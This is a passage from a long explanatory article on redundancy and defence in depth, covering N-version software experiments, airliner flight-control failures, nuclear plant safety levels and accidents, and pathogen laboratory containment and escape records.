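Voting still reduced failures by a factor of about 18. In a later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report that a single version failed on an average of 700 inputs per million, and a group of three voting versions on 40 per million. Independent versions with the same individual failure rates would have failed together on only about one input per million, so the voting groups failed roughly 40 times as often as independence predicts. In the beta-factor model, the groups' failure rate corresponds to a β of about 0.06.

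### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) computer scientist who had done most to promote N-version programming, and from several of his former students. They argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise with small programs and too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults. They also cited a UCLA study of six flight-control programs that had only one identical pair among their 82 faults.

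Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study had counted identical faults but had not measured how often the programs failed on the same input, which is the relevant measure for a voter. Two different faults, even in unrelated parts of two programs, can produce wrong answers on the same input. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the six programs had little room to differ. The 200 tests, which the critics had called inadequate, were only an entry check for the experiment, in addition to the students' own testing.

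Knight and Leveson disagreed with a critic about what counts as a failure. The critic argued that a voting system fails only if a majority gives the same wrong answer, because otherwise the voter can detect that something is wrong. For Knight and Leveson, a system that gives no answer when someone needs one has also failed. Which view is right depends on whether the system has a safe state. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the programs disagreed, so detecting a disagreement was enough to prevent a collision. An aircraft in flight cannot stop in this way, so it still needs an answer when its programs disagree.

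The narrow finding that versions do not fail independently has held up well. A NASA-led team, which included one of the critics, had 20 programs written at four universities, ran them on 921,000 inputs, and also rejected independence. Voting among three versions still reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002, an improvement of about 30 times. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on N-version programming for failure rates as low as one in a billion, but they never claimed to have proved it useless. All of these experiments used students and fairly small programs, so the size of the benefit in industry remains uncertain.

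The question matters in practice again because language models make it easy to produce extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions written to the same specification, although the models may share errors as the students did.

### Why hard inputs link separate programs

Programmers who have never communicated or copied from the same book can still write programs that fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA explained this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), a year before Knight and Leveson's full paper.

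Imagine a very large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of their programs that would fail on it. A programmer chosen at random produces a failure on a randomly chosen input with probability p, which is the average of θ over all inputs. If two programmers work separately, both of their programs fail on a given input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

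**P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ**

The p² term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance term measures how much inputs vary in difficulty. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it raises the probability that both programs fail.

Suppose that 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and the other 1% are hard enough that 10% of programs fail on each. A typical program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but they actually both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, or one in 10,000. When one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other program has a 10% chance of failing too.

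Eckhardt and Lee worked through a more gradual example in which about 99% of inputs caused no failures and the hardest made 10% of programs fail. A single version failed on average twice in 10,000 inputs. Voting among five versions would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude if failures were independent, but by only about two in their model. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions in the model, compared with five under independence. They chose these figures for illustration because nobody had measured how difficulty varies in real software.

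Some inputs may cause more than half of the programs to fail. On those inputs, adding versions makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. In one of the pair's examples, failures became rarer as the number of versions rose to seven, and then more common again.

These results are averages over programs chosen at random. Two particular programs may do better than independence predicts, and if they fail on entirely different inputs, they never fail together. Designers can try to achieve this by giving the teams different methods or sensors, so that what is hard for one is easy for the other. Merely separating the teams does not help with a problem that is hard for everyone.

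### Dissimilar computers on airliners

Aircraft makers use diversity despite these doubts. The Airbus A310 has two different programs controlling its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give the wing extra lift at low speed. As Knight and Leveson describe it, the programs run on different microprocessors, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much for too long. Because the crew can land safely without the system, it only has to detect an error, not determine which program is right.

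Flight-control computers must keep working, so some aircraft combine extra computers with differences in design. The Airbus A330 has three primary flight-control computers, backed up by two secondary ones of a different design. Boeing's 777 has three main flight computers, each containing three makes of processor. This guards against a flaw in one chip design but not against a mistake in their shared requirements.

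When an A330 landed at Taipei in June 2020, all three of its primary computers shut down at touchdown, so none could back up the others. The aircraft lost its spoilers (panels that cut the wing's lift so that the wheels can grip), its automatic brakes and both thrust reversers. Manual braking still worked, and the pilots stopped about 30 feet from the end of the runway, according to the Aviation Safety Network. None of the 87 people on board was hurt.

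Each primary computer has two channels, one that issues commands and one that checks them, and shuts itself down if they disagree. Daniels (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, reports the Taiwanese investigators' conclusion that the channels were not synchronised closely enough. As a result, a check meant to shut down one faulty computer shut down all three identical ones. A backup with a different design protects only the functions it also performs. The secondary computers could still move the control surfaces, and the manual brakes did not depend on the primary computers, but the aircraft had no working substitute for the spoilers, automatic brakes and reversers.

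### The single sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors, one on each side of the nose, that measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when that angle appeared too high, acted on only one of the sensors on any given flight.

In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high, and in March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight failed shortly after take-off. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it, until the aircraft crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

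Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The FAA's rule against single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so it did not apply. Boeing therefore first went wrong in estimating how severe an MCAS malfunction would be, before anyone calculated how often a sensor might fail.

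Boeing's redesigned software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. The comparison cannot identify which sensor is wrong, but it does not have to, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. This check would have caught the faulty readings in both accidents, but it would not detect a fault if ice froze both sensors at the same wrong angle.

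## How do nuclear plants combine the three approaches?

A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it has shut down. Its designers have to ensure that three functions keep working in almost any circumstances: controlling the power, cooling the fuel and confining the radioactive material. They surround the fuel with physical barriers, then add levels of defence to protect those barriers.

### The barriers around the fuel

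Most of the radioactive material in a working reactor forms inside the fuel as uranium atoms split. The IAEA counts four barriers between this material and the public in a water-cooled plant. The first is the fuel pellets, which hold most of the material. The second is the cladding, the sealed metal tubes that enclose the pellets. The third is the steel vessel and pipes around the cladding, which hold the cooling water. The fourth is the containment building, which can withstand pressure and must meet a strict limit on leakage.

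A single event can affect several of these barriers. An earthquake, for example, shakes all four at once. *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, by Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud of the French utility EDF, points out that a broken coolant pipe can also damage the cladding, because the fuel overheats when it loses its water. In many plants, thin tubes separate the reactor's water from the steam that leaves the building to drive the turbine. If one of these tubes bursts, radioactive water can escape the cooling system and bypass the containment building.

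### The five levels of defence

Barriers alone do not give enough assurance, according to the IAEA's advisory group, because nothing protects the barriers themselves. Its 1996 report, known as INSAG-10, therefore sets out five levels of defence:

| Level | Aim | Main means | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Safety margins, proven materials, good construction, trained staff | Robustness |
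| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Automatic controls, monitoring, inspection | Robustness |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Emergency cooling and other safety systems | Redundancy, with containment |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Extra equipment, accident management by staff | Containment, with improvised backups |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release | Off-site emergency plans | Containment |

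For a coolant pipe, Level 1 means tough steel and careful welding. At Level 2, instruments detect a small leak and the operators shut the reactor down before the leak grows. If the pipe breaks anyway, Level 3 safety systems pump in water and seal the containment building. If those systems fail too, staff at Level 4 can pump in fresh water from any source they can find, and release steam through filters so that the building doesn't burst. At Level 5, local authorities tell people to stay indoors, leave the area or avoid certain foods.

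The advisory group does not let operators use accident management to excuse a weak design, or drop emergency plans because the plant's design is strong.

Some accidents skip levels. A sudden pipe break goes straight to Level 3, for example. Veneau and colleagues give typical figures for the levels that remain: Levels 2 and 3 each fail less than once in 1,000 demands, and Level 4 about once in ten. Suppose that something goes wrong at a plant once in ten years. If the levels fail independently, a large release follows with a yearly probability of about

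**0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00000001**

or once in 100 million years. Now add an invented flood that comes once in 1,000 years and disables Levels 2 and 3 together. Only Level 4 then stands in the way, and the flood alone causes a large release about once in 10,000 years (0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year). As in the beta-factor model, the shared cause accounts for nearly all of the risk.

### The single-failure criterion

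Designers decide how many backups Level 3 needs mainly by applying the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work even if any one of its components fails. If one pump can cool the core, the plant needs at least two, and if cooling takes two pumps, it needs at least three. Some designs add another pump so that the system still works if one fails while another is under repair.

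The criterion is easy to check, but it ignores how likely each failure is. A valve that sticks once in ten demands and one that sticks once in 10,000 both count as one failure. Prasad Kadambi, a retired NRC engineer, argues in Nuclear Engineering International that plant designs therefore account for some single failures that hardly affect safety but leave out some combinations of failures that matter a great deal.

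Two diesel generators satisfy the criterion for backup power, but a common cause can stop both. American regulators recognised this well before Fukushima and required plants to be able to cope for a time with a "station blackout", the loss of all alternating-current power from the grid and the emergency generators.

Applying the criterion to every activity in a plant would not be a good solution either. Kadambi thinks this would greatly increase costs and that the added complexity could create new ways to fail.

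### Shutting down without power

Reactor shutdown is the best-known example of fail-safe design. Control rods stop the chain reaction by absorbing the neutrons that keep it going. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. If the power fails, the magnets let go and the rods fall in within a few seconds. Boiling-water reactors, the type at Fukushima, push the rods up from below with stored pressure, which also works without outside power.

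Designers also assume that one control rod may stick, and make sure the others can stop the reaction without it. A shared fault could still keep the rods from entering the core, so American regulators required additional equipment for that case. Pressurised-water plants installed a separate system that stops the turbine and starts backup feedwater to remove heat.

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because the radioactive material in it continues to decay. This heat is about 6% of full power just after shutdown and still more than 1% an hour later. Units 2 to 5 at Fukushima each generated 784 megawatts of electricity, which takes roughly 2,400 megawatts of heat. An hour after shutdown from full power, the core of such a reactor still gives off some 30 megawatts of heat.

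Gravity can stop the chain reaction, but most plants built so far need working pumps or valves for days to remove the heat that remains after shutdown. Shutdown in these plants is fail-safe, but if they lose all power, they have a limited time before their fuel overheats.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a cooling-water pump stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the valve opened as designed but then failed to close. INSAG-10 gives relief valves of this kind as an example of Level 2 equipment, which is meant to control disturbances, but this valve turned a disturbance into a loss of coolant.

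A control room light showed only that the power used to open the valve was off, but the operators thought it meant the valve had shut. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. More than a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes. Closing a second valve on the same line would have stopped the loss.

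Level 3 also worked at first. The emergency pumps started, but the operators cut back the flow because they concluded from another gauge that the reactor held too much water. Having several pumps did not help, because one mistaken decision reduced the flow from all of them. The IAEA's advisory group later warned that such "errors of commission" can trigger common-cause failures and are hard to analyse because people can take so many different wrong actions. The sociologist Charles Perrow blamed the plant's complexity more than its staff.

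About half of the core at Three Mile Island melted, but the containment building stayed intact and held almost all of the radioactive material, according to the NRC. Its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the releases as small, with no detectable health effects. The building protected the public even though nobody understood what was happening inside it. By late morning, officials were measuring radioactive gas off the site but did not know that the core had melted.

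Afterwards, plants changed their instructions for operators. Earlier procedures generally required operators to identify the accident before following the steps for it. Under the newer ones, operators respond to symptoms such as falling pressure, whatever the cause. Some countries also assigned a safety engineer to work with the operators during abnormal events, which the advisory group describes as a kind of human redundancy and diversity.

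### Chernobyl

At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators' rule-breaking exposed the reactor's weaknesses at Level 1. When its cooling water boiled, the power tended to rise, which boiled more water. Its shutdown system also wasn't fail-safe, which requires every step on the way to the safe state to be safe. The control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, which could increase the power in the bottom of the core for the first few seconds as the rods went in. This effect probably contributed to the surge that destroyed the reactor when the operators pressed the shutdown button.

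The plant had strong compartments around some of its coolant pipes but no full containment building. The reactor sat beneath an ordinary industrial hall, and the explosion exposed the core to the open air.

A full containment building might have reduced the release, but it might not have survived. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) lists runaway power among the events that could wreck a core so quickly that the containment also fails early. Designers have to "practically eliminate" such events by making them physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. Protection against runaway power therefore depends on the physics of the core and on shutdown systems that work in time, because the later levels of defence can't be relied on.

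Level 5 was also slow. The authorities began evacuating Pripyat, the town next to the plant, about a day and a half after the explosion. The IAEA's advisory group saw the accident as evidence of inadequate defence in depth and of the need for effective regulators and a strong safety culture.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut all outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down as designed, while Units 4, 5 and 6 were already out of service for maintenance or refuelling. The emergency diesel generators also started as intended.

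Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. The plant's owner had prepared for waves of about 6 metres, and the water reached about 14. Slides by Hirose (2024) show it coming over a 10-metre seawall. The tsunami stopped 11 of the 12 emergency generators listed by Tokai University (2025). A table from the ICTP, a physics institute in Italy, lists 13 generators, including one more at Unit 4.

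Each unit had enough generators to survive the failure of one, but the same flood reached nearly all of them. It also soaked batteries and electrical panels, so staff at some units lost their instruments and lights and had to open valves by hand or with car batteries. The flood had made Level 3 fail and disabled much of what Level 4 depended on, and the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

The containment performed much worse than at Three Mile Island. Plants of this type fill the containment with nitrogen so that hydrogen from overheated fuel cannot burn there. INSAG-10 assigns this measure to Level 4. The hydrogen leaked into the surrounding reactor buildings, which had no such protection, and exploded. Around 150,000 people left their homes, and Level 5 became the main remaining protection for the public.

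The one generator that kept running, at Unit 6, was cooled by air, while most of the others relied on seawater. Operators shared its power between Units 5 and 6, and neither core melted. Diversity clearly helped but was not enough by itself. Units 2 and 4 each had an air-cooled generator that stayed dry, but the water flooded the electrical panels that connected these generators to the plant, so they could not supply power. The generator at Unit 6 stood on higher ground, and its connections survived. The operators also had more time at Units 5 and 6 because both reactors had been shut down for weeks or months and their fuel was producing much less heat.

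### Independence after 2011

INSAG-10 had already called the independence of the levels "a key element" in 1996, and had named floods among the threats to it. After Fukushima, regulators asked more persistently whether the levels in existing plants were independent. An IAEA mission to Japan in 2011 found insufficient defence in depth against tsunamis.

The IAEA's current design rules, revised in 2016, require the levels to be independent "as far as is practicable". In particular, the equipment for dealing with melted fuel should be as separate as practicable from the ordinary safety systems. It is needed when those systems have failed, so it is of little use if the same flood or fault disables both.

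How much separation this requires depends partly on where one level ends and the next begins. If several safety systems have failed but the core has not melted, the IAEA has usually assigned the situation to Level 4. The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) assigns it to Level 3 because the aim is still to prevent melting. Veneau and colleagues say that a plant can follow either scheme, but that following both would add to independence requirements that are already hard to meet.

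They also argue that fully separate equipment at every level would add much complexity for little benefit. A cooling-water system that runs all the time is more reliable than one that starts only in an emergency, so using the same system for normal operation and emergencies can make sense. New plants have only two or three types of control computer to share among the levels, and nobody can realistically build a second, different containment building. The EPR, a large French-designed reactor, has two identical lines for releasing pressure, one to prevent the core from melting and one for use after it melts. Having two lines protects against a broken valve in one, but not against a design error in both.

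The US response focused more on portable equipment. The NRC ordered plants to prepare to bring in extra equipment when they lose power or cooling. After the 2001 terrorist attacks, American plants had already studied how to reach a safe state after losing large parts of the site. Such measures have an important advantage over a higher seawall because they do not depend on predicting what will disable the installed equipment. But staff still have to reach the plant and connect the portable equipment before the fuel overheats.

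### The IAEA's 2024 assessment method

The IAEA's 2024 assessment method gives operators a systematic way to look for missing defences. It uses "objective trees", diagrams that start from a level of defence and work down to the measures that support it. One branch starts with the need to prevent a dangerous rise in power. A control rod that moves out of the core by mistake could cause such a rise by speeding up the chain reaction. The branch ends with eight measures against this fault, including a limit on how fast rods can move, monitoring of their position and a fast shutdown system.

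Reviewers work through the tree from the bottom. They check which measures the plant has, judge whether these prevent the fault, and then decide whether the safety function above it is secure. The full set has 62 trees, derived from 53 safety principles.

The IAEA acknowledges that the levels cannot be fully independent, because they share some equipment, depend on people and face the same hazards. Of the 53 principles, 26 apply to all of Levels 1 to 4. These principles include quality of construction, maintenance and learning from operating experience. Poor maintenance can therefore weaken all four levels at once, even if each has its own pumps and cables. This fits the international failure records, in which complete losses came mainly from human actions in design and operation.

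A completed tree shows whether a measure is in place, but not how likely it is to work. The IAEA sets no strict threshold for what is sufficient. The method also leaves out the side effects of added complexity in a plant. Reviewers can use the method to find gaps, but it cannot replace the risk estimates and safety cases that support a decision to run the plant.

### Did Fukushima refute defence in depth?

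Most nuclear organisations say that the Fukushima accident did not invalidate defence in depth. The IAEA director general's report on the accident, as quoted in *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary by the British pro-nuclear group SONE, concludes that the concept "remains valid" but that plants need to apply it better at every level. Veneau and colleagues agree, and say that the main error was underestimating the flood from a credible tsunami. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 2* says that the equipment was very reliable within its design basis, but that the plants' designers had not given enough thought to extreme natural events beyond it.

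Others blame institutions. Japan's parliamentary inquiry concluded that the accident was "clearly 'man-made'", as Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) reports. The IAEA director general's report found that the industry had assumed such an accident was "simply unthinkable", and that neither regulators nor the government challenged this, according to NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable Says IAEA Fukushima Report*. These were failures in how people applied defence in depth, but they also show a weakness in the concept. Defence in depth is supposed to compensate for human error, but the same people choose the design basis for several levels, so one shared assumption can weaken them all.

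Kadambi is more critical of the engineering. He thinks conventional design did well at Fukushima, since equipment withstood more than its designers had planned for, but that the "rudimentary" form of defence in depth based on the single-failure criterion was inadequate. He also notes that defence in depth has never been precisely defined. This makes the concept hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any accident on poor application.

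The accident record provides a partial check. In 1988 the IAEA's advisory group set a target for future plants of less than one severely damaged core in 100,000 plant-years, which INSAG-10 later repeated. By 2011 the world's plants had had three major accidents in roughly 14,000 reactor-years, or about one in 4,700 reactor-years. None of the three plants had to meet that target, and three accidents are too few for a precise rate. Still, any calculated rate below the target for a newer plant depends heavily on how well analysts account for events that defeat several levels together.

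Fukushima showed that a plant designed with five levels may not have five independent ones in practice. The survival of Units 5 and 6 still supports the claim that several independent levels are safer than one. Defenders of this approach are right that better flood protection could have prevented the accident, but another plant may have a different shared weakness that nobody has found yet.

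## How do laboratories contain pathogens, and how often does it fail?

Laboratories that study dangerous microbes rely on containment constantly because their staff have to handle the hazard itself, whereas a nuclear plant's containment building matters mainly after other defences have failed. Laboratories can also tolerate less leakage, because a virus that infects one worker can multiply and spread to other people, while chlorine leaking from a tank thins out as it drifts away.

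In the United States, the standard guide to laboratory work with pathogens is the *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first issued the manual in 1984. It is advisory, although the 5th edition (2009) noted that some laws had since made its guidance mandatory. No single federal law enforces laboratory safety with penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. The exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates a list of especially dangerous microbes and toxins.

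### Risk assessment and the four levels

CDC calls risk assessment the manual's core principle because no single document could cover every combination of microbe, procedure and precaution. The sixth edition divides the assessment into six steps, according to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021). Staff identify the hazards of the microbe, then those of the planned procedures. They choose a biosafety level and any extra precautions, and ask specialists to review the plan. They then check that workers are competent and equipment is sound, and repeat the assessment as the work changes.

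The level therefore depends on the work as well as the microbe. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Biological Safety Manual*, which follows the national one closely, warns against equating the four levels with NIH's four "risk groups" for microbes. For example, HIV is in Risk Group 3, but hospital laboratories usually work at Level 2 when processing blood that may contain it, because the virus does not spread through the air.

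| Level | Microbes | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well understood, and not known to consistently make healthy adults ill | Washing hands, decontaminating waste, no eating | Coats and gloves at an open bench | A door and a sink |
| 2 | Cause human disease, with moderate risk | Restricted access, training in handling pathogens | A safety cabinet for work that may splash or create fine airborne droplets | Self-closing doors |
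| 3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Live material leaves only in two sealed containers, one inside the other | A cabinet for all work with live material where possible | Two self-closing doors in a row, sealed surfaces, inward airflow |
| 4 | Often fatal, can spread through the air, no vaccine or treatment | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, daily checks of vital systems | Air-supplied suits, or fully sealed cabinets | Airlocks, a sealed inner shell, separate ventilation |

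Each biosafety level adds to the requirements of the one below. Anthropic, an AI developer, later modelled its "AI safety levels" loosely on this scheme. In biosafety, "containment" covers practices, equipment and the building together. UNC-Chapel Hill regards strictly following standard working practices as the most important element of containment.

### Cabinets, filters and suits

Primary barriers enclose the hazard or the worker, and secondary barriers are features of the building. The main primary barrier is the biological safety cabinet, usually a ventilated box with a work surface inside and an opening at the front for the worker's arms. CDC and NIH's *Appendix A—Primary Containment for Biohazards* describes three classes. A Class I cabinet draws room air in through the opening, away from the worker, and filters it on the way out. Class II cabinets also blow filtered air down over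 the work surface to keep the sample clean. Class III cabinets are gas-tight boxes that workers reach into through attached gloves.

Early clean-air cubicles, by contrast, protected only the sample. They blew filtered air across the work and at the worker, so they were unsafe for infectious material.

Air enters a Class II cabinet at 75 to 100 feet per minute, depending on the type. Even the higher speed is only about a third of walking pace, so a sweeping arm movement can disturb the airflow and let microbes out. Laboratories keep cabinets away from doors and busy passages for the same reason.

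The filters are known as HEPA (high-efficiency particulate air) filters. Those in most cabinets catch at least 99.99% of particles about 0.3 micrometres across, the size that most easily gets through. They catch larger and smaller particles, including viruses, more efficiently still. Level 4 laboratories pass their exhaust air through two such filters in a row. If each lets through at most one particle in 10,000, the pair lets through at most

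**0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001**

or one in 100 million.

The second filter should catch at least 99.99% of whatever passes the first, because that rating applies to the particle size that is hardest to catch. Hard-to-catch particles therefore shouldn't link the two filters' failures in the way that hard inputs linked those of separate programs. This assumes that both filters are intact and properly fitted. CDC and NIH warn that dropping a filter or storing it badly can tear it along the glued edge, so technicians test the filters after installation, after every move and at least once a year.

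A hose supplies air to the full-body suits worn at Level 4, keeping the pressure inside the suit higher than in the room. If the suit gets a small tear, air blows out through it and carries microbes away from the wearer.

### Inward airflow

Laboratories keep the air pressure inside a room lower than the pressure outside by using fans that extract more air than they supply. Air then enters through any crack or worn door seal, and microbes floating in the room stay there until the exhaust removes them. This makes many small leaks harmless even if nobody finds them, whereas a room that relied only on its walls would need to have no cracks at all.

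Laboratories use differences in air pressure to keep contaminated air from escaping. In a common type of Class II safety cabinet, low-pressure spaces surround the high-pressure spaces that hold contaminated air, so any leak flows back into the cabinet. In a Level 3 laboratory, air flows from clean areas towards contaminated ones. People pass through an airlock whose doors open only one at a time, which maintains the pressure difference.

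Inward airflow needs power, unlike control rods that fall by gravity. CDC and NIH describe a dangerous partial failure in one type of cabinet. If the building's exhaust stops but the cabinet's own supply fan keeps running, air flows out towards the worker, who may not notice because the cabinet still sounds normal. Since the early 1980s, manufacturers have fitted an interlock that switches off the supply fan when the exhaust is too weak. With both fans off, the cabinet no longer protects the worker properly, but it doesn't blow microbes out.

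At Level 3, the laboratory's airflow must not reverse when something fails, according to UNC-Chapel Hill. A gauge or similar device at the entrance shows staff whether air is moving the right way, and the laboratory tests the whole system every year.

Pathogens can also escape in waste or on equipment. An effluent system treats liquid waste with heat or chemicals before it reaches the sewer. Solid waste and equipment can go through an autoclave, a steam steriliser, which at Level 4 has a door on the contaminated side and another on the clean side. Level 3 laboratories do not always need effluent treatment or filters on their exhaust air. They can release unfiltered air if it disperses away from people and air intakes, and add stronger measures where the risk assessment shows they are needed.

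Some agricultural laboratories keep infected cattle loose in a room. Cattle are too large for a containment cabinet, so the room itself is the primary barrier and the building has one fewer layer of containment.

### Biological containment

Biologists can also weaken the organism so that it cannot live outside the laboratory. This idea became prominent in February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They discussed recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, often inside a bacterium. The year before, leading researchers had called for a pause in some recombinant DNA experiments because nobody knew how dangerous they were. The participants at Asilomar concluded that most of the work could resume if researchers matched containment to the estimated risk, and they recommended biological barriers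 as well as physical ones.

NIH turned this into guidelines in 1976. They required that, for one class of approved bacterial hosts, no more than about one cell in 10⁸ survive, or pass the inserted DNA to another organism, under test conditions meant to represent the outside world. The first such host was a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that needed nutrients it would not find in the human gut.

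A survival rate of one in 100 million is easier to demonstrate than the aviation target because bacteria are far easier to test in large numbers than aircraft. By the rule of three, finding no survivors among about 300 million cells supports the figure with 95% confidence, and a millilitre of bacterial culture can hold a billion cells.

A host that meets the limit could still survive outside the laboratory. A litre of that culture holds about a trillion cells, so if all of it escaped, a host exactly at the limit would leave about 10,000 survivors, which could then multiply. The test also assumes that its conditions resemble those in a real sewer or human gut, and that no hardier strain has contaminated the flask.

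Biological containment nevertheless has an advantage over every barrier in the building, because it works whether the organism leaves through the air, down a drain or inside a worker, and a power cut does not affect it. This makes it a good example of diversity. But it is often unavailable where it is most needed, because researchers studying how a dangerous virus causes disease may need the virus in its dangerous form.

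### How the barriers have failed

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter without recording it in the logbook, and that the next shift had started the equipment with no filter in place. His account is second-hand, but there is little doubt that the spores came from the plant. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of it.

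The filter was apparently the last barrier between the equipment and the city, and that protection depended on a handwritten note. In Alibek's account, the machinery could run without the filter, which an interlock could have prevented.

Poor working practices led to several laboratory infections with SARS after the 2003 epidemic. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) counts six, with one in Singapore, one in Taiwan and four at the same laboratory in Beijing. The student in Singapore was working with a different virus, but the sample had been contaminated with SARS. The Taiwanese researcher worked in a Level 4 laboratory but cleaned up a spill without proper protection. Investigators traced the Beijing infections to virus that staff had used outside the high-containment area because they wrongly believed they had inactivated it. One infected student travelled home by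 train, and her mother, who cared for her, caught SARS and died. China reported nine cases in that outbreak in April 2004, including a nurse who had treated the student.

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, pigs and sheep, broke out on farms near a site at Pirbright, in southern England, shared by a government-funded research institute and a vaccine manufacturer. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old, damaged drainage pipes on the way to the site's final treatment plant. Heavy rain then probably brought it to the surface, and construction vehicles carried contaminated mud past a farm. Eight farms had infected animals before the outbreak ended. The treatment plant worked, but the pipes leading to it also had to contain live virus, and they were in poor condition. The organisations had discussed replacing them for years without settling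 who would pay.

In June 2014, staff at a CDC Level 3 laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria to kill them, using a procedure that nobody had properly validated for the purpose. They checked samples for 24 hours, saw no growth, and sent the material to laboratories with less protection. About a week later, a colleague noticed bacteria growing on a plate left in the incubator. CDC monitored or treated about 80 staff for possible exposure, and none fell ill. The following year, the US Department of Defense found that an army laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax as inactivated for more than a decade.

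When inactivation fails, staff may deliberately carry live material past the cabinet, filters and airlock, believing it is dead. In the terms used for nuclear plants, that mistaken belief is a common cause, because it defeats all three barriers at once. Checking for survivors helps, but a small sample can miss them. If ten live spores remain in a tube and staff test a tenth of the contents, each spore has a 90% chance of being in the untested part, so the test misses all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). UNC-Chapel Hill requires laboratories to support their inactivation methods with data from their own tests, and the sixth edition of the national manual added an appendix on inactivation.

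### Counts of infections and escapes

US laboratories that handle the most tightly regulated microbes and toxins must report releases to the government. They filed 639 such reports from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 people had approved access to these materials in 2010. If that number was typical of the whole period, roughly 1.5 in every 10,000 of them were infected each year.

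Eleven infections without further spread are weak evidence that the next one will not spread. Solving (1 − p)¹¹ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 24% on the chance that an infection spreads. That chance also depends heavily on the microbe. Brucellosis and tularaemia, two bacterial diseases well known among laboratory workers, rarely pass between people. SARS spreads between people more readily, and one of the six laboratory SARS infections in 2003–04 started an outbreak.

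Canada made reporting mandatory for a wider range of laboratories and began collecting the reports in 2015. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 confirmed exposure incidents in 2022, or 3.8 for every 100 active licences. Two led to suspected infections. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that caused infections over those six years. Most of the people affected were well educated and experienced, so inexperience does not explain most of these infections. Six of the nine incidents involved *Salmonella* or *E. coli*, which are common and much less feared than the microbes in Level 4 laboratories.

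To count incidents worldwide, researchers have to search published reports. The largest recent count, cited in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, found 309 incidents from 2000 to 2021, involving 51 pathogens. Eight of the incidents were fatal. The average of about 14 incidents a year is almost certainly far too low. Canada, with about 0.5% of the world's population, averaged 1.5 infection incidents a year, and the same rate per person worldwide would give around 300 a year. Canada has more laboratories per person than most countries, so 300 is probably too high, but even a tenth of that would be twice the published average.

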